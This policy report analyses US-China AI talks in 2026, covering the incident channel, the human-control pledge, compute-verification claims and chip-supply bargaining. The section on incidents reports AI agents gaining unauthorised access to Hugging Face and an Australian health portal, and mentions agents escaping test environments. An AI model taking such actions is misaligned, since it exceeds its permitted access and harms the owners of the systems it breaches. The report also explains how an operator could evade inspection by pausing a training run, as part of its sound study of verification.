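| Rules on AI in weapons | What the device is and how it behaves | Yes, where civilian and military devices look alike |

Rules that avoid determining what computing is for also have drawbacks. Restricted access requires equipment that both sides trust, and a quota leaves a known amount of computing unchecked. Negotiators could combine the two. Large military clusters would issue automated statements of compliance, and each party could keep a small quota for places too secret for any monitoring, such as a submarine or a field headquarters. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the quota for the whole country could be no more than about 80 H100-equivalents to rule out a prohibited run within a year.

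## US and Chinese proposals and talks in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the US treasury secretary, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had announced no limit on training compute, no definition of a covered chip or model, and no form of inspection.

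### One dialogue with two names

US and Chinese officials held an earlier round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat those talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had once used climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised discussion of safety and national security.

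The current dialogue dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place during trade consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, as the dialogue's leaders. The same two negotiators therefore handle AI safety, tariffs and chip sales, which makes it easier to trade concessions across the three issues.

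The American position was less cooperative in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his Washington summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI should always remain under human control. Meanwhile, Bessent had disclosed an American proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

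Each government published its own account of the summit. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. China's account is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
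| Stated purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list of eight outcomes includes no such agreement. Trump uses the term for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The MIRI draft uses the same term for a hypothetical system capable of destroying humanity. If negotiators copied the American wording into a binding agreement, the parties could disagree about whether it covered every chatbot or no existing system. The Chinese term avoids that dispute but is too broad to define a covered system. Neither government's passage on AI defines its term or what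 counts as an incident.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent set out his aims for the November meeting in a speech on the 10th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgement. Exchanging testing methods would help prepare for a compute agreement, because the parties would need some shared view of which models are dangerous before they could choose a threshold.

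Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

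The Korea Times had taken the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' meeting itself, which took place with Bessent present. It is unclear whether Bessent and He Lifeng also held a second working session by the end of November, or whether officials exchanged any testing methods.

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, but the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide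 which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment had no verification either, but both sides knew which decision it covered.

### What counts as an incident

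An incident channel requires much less of governments than a limit on compute, since each side chooses what to report and there are no inspections. The two sides would still have to define which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

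The experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She added that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

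The choice of trigger would determine whether two incidents from 2026 required a warning. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the Australian breach, because the portal is in neither the United States nor China. Chan's would probably cover neither incident, unless the damage was greater than these accounts suggest. A rule covering unauthorised access anywhere would require a warning about both.

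A low reporting threshold would produce more warnings, but each one could expose secrets. A government reporting that an agent had escaped its test environment would have to reveal something about the model's abilities and the developer's security. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects such information. With a high threshold, a government that received no warnings could not tell whether its rival had suffered no serious incident or had decided that a serious one fell just below the threshold.

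Missile launches are an easier subject for a notification agreement than misbehavior by AI agents. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have been bound to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. A launch is a distinct event that the other side's satellites can usually see, so each country can usually tell when the other has failed to give notice. By contrast, nobody outside a company can routinely see an agent misbehaving on its internal network.

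A compute threshold could define part of the duty more precisely. For example, the parties might agree to report any unauthorised access by a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers would know in advance which models needed an incident procedure, and the two governments would practise counting training compute the same way before anything more serious depended on it. The rule would miss smaller models that caused harm, so the parties would need a second trigger based on damage.

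An emergency line also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Governments might find it harder to cut off a technical office that exchanged routine reports every month than to ignore a line reserved for emergencies, though this is a guess about politics.

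### Turning a goal into a claim

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper meant to support dialogue. They draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together. They discuss how to turn a governance goal into "concrete, checkable claims" and describe three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the countries could conduct verification research that both would trust. They conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research, testing and work with governments and industry.

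Suppose the goal is to prevent either country from surprising the other with a far more powerful model. Inspectors could not check that directly, but the parties could turn it into a commitment to give notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American state laws. The claim for the example data centre would then be that no training run begun there since the last inspection has passed 10^26 FLOP, which gives inspectors a place, a period, a quantity and a unit.

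It also turns out to be fairly easy to check. The worst case for the inspectors is that all 20,000 H100s train one model at 8-bit precision and reach their full theoretical speed:

- 20,000 × 1,978 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days

No real training run achieves that speed. If inspectors visited every four weeks, and seals and cameras showed that nobody had added chips between visits, the claim would have to be true whatever the chips had been running. The inspectors would not need to see any code, logs or customer data, so the defence contractor's work would stay secret.

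With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same worst case takes just under three days, so monthly counting would no longer be enough. An operator could also get around the claim by saving a half-trained model before an inspection and resuming training afterwards, because the claim covers only runs begun since the last visit. A better claim would be that no model at the site had received more than 10^26 FLOP in total, including training elsewhere. To check that, inspectors would need to know what the chips had been computing and where each model came from.

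The paper's three labels fit different kinds of evidence for this harder claim. Oversight would probably include auditors who read training records and question staff. Proof suggests mathematical evidence that a recorded computation produced a particular model, and infrastructure suggests equipment such as network taps and power meters. Each can make up for some weakness in the others. A mathematical proof about one training run can't reveal a second, unrecorded run, but a power meter might show that the site used more electricity than the declared work would explain, and an auditor could then ask about the difference.

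The military commitment from Shenzhen is much harder to turn into a claim that can be checked. One possible claim is that a named officer approved every strike that an AI system recommended. The evidence would be military records, which the inspected government writes and keeps. An officer's signature would not show whether the officer had considered the recommendation before approving it.

The two countries have done joint research on verification before. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The programme ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. Similar accusations could end a joint AI programme. Using openly available models and chips would reduce that risk, because neither side could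 be accused of learning secrets from the work.

According to published accounts, the official dialogue has not taken up this work. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. In the same report, IFP notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

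### Whether verification can replace trust

Some writers in both countries think that better technology could make up for the lack of trust. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that outsiders should not have to accept a developer's word. Dong writes that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and that cryptography can already prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

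An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, applies similar reasoning to a treaty. Each country would run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it had run that program on the right data. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

It is encouraging that a Chinese and an American publication describe such similar tools, although Dong's article is an expert's opinion, not Chinese policy. Both are more optimistic than the current state of zero-knowledge proofs justifies. A country would also have to trust that the "right data" were complete and included any data from undeclared sites.

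Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is sceptical for a different reason. In his view, reported by VOA, the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship can support. The United States has an advantage in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

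McGuire's objection would stand even if verification worked perfectly, because reliable inspections remove the fear that a rival will cheat but give neither country a reason to want the agreement's terms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and verification.

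Washington and Beijing have so far begun with alerts, which are the easiest step and need no verification to get started. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September, according to Roytburg. He would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify commitments, and then create a global alert system. Starting with alerts may build habits of communication, but it will not produce the inspection tools that a compute limit would need.

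### How chip supplies shape the bargaining

China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place. Trump has said that the United States is leading and China is second, and that "whoever wins SI wins". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan concludes that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent similarly argued that American laboratories had to maintain their lead.

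How much of that lead an agreement preserved would depend on which inputs it covered. Estimates put China's stock at 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide, so a freeze on the number of chips would hold China at roughly 7% to 13% of the total. A limit on the size of each training run would treat the two countries more equally. At 40% utilisation, 1.4 million H100-equivalents could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in about 50 hours, so China would have enough chips for any run allowed under a limit of that size. The United States could still carry out more runs and serve more users, but it could no longer use its larger stock to train bigger models than China could.

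Other choices in the definition would also favour one side. The preferences in this table are inferred from each country's chip supply, and neither government has stated them.

| Question | Answer that suits the United States | Answer that suits China |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agreement limit? | Each country's stock, frozen at today's level | The size of a training run, or an equal stock for each country |
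| Do slower chips count? | Yes, by adding up all the chips at a site | Only if each chip passes a speed threshold |
| How is a cluster measured? | By speed and memory | By speed alone |
| Who is charged for rented computing? | The country where the customer has its headquarters | The country where the chips are |

Slower chips matter because American export rules have left Chinese buyers with many of them. A million H20s have the combined speed of about 150,000 H100s, but a treaty that covered only chips with a total processing performance above 4,800 would exclude them all. The memory test in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, by contrast, is stricter on H20s than on H100s. It limits an unregistered site to 13 H20s, which together are only about as fast as two H100s, but would allow 16 H100s. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that the rule treats the same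 amount of computation differently depending on whose chips perform it. An American negotiator could reply that memory determines how large a model the chips can hold.

The United States and China already disagree over rented computing. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American rule on overseas data centres, which the Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If an agreement counted rented chips against the allowance of the customer's country, its inspectors would need rental records from data centres in third countries. Counting them against the host country's allowance would be simpler, but a Chinese company could then train a model in Malaysia without using any of China's allowance.

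The American negotiating position may weaken over time. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them, and Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent takes China's few orders for the H200, the best NVIDIA chip it can buy under licence, as a sign that China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can bargain with access to its chips for years, but if China catches up sooner, Washington will have less to offer in return for inspections of Chinese factories.

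Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to Roytburg, so they are the obvious concession to offer China in exchange for accepting inspections. The MIRI draft proposes a similar exchange, in which members could buy chips more easily. But Trump was moving toward tighter controls in November, when he said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

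Other countries also have an interest in any agreement between the US and China. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Washington and Beijing settled a definition of dual-use inputs between themselves, as the council in the MIRI draft would allow, states that had no vote on it might raise the same objection.

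China can also bargain with its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Because the same officials were handling trade and AI, the first agreed definition of a restricted chip could come out of a dispute over minerals and tariffs, before anyone had settled what the definition would need to cover in a safety agreement.
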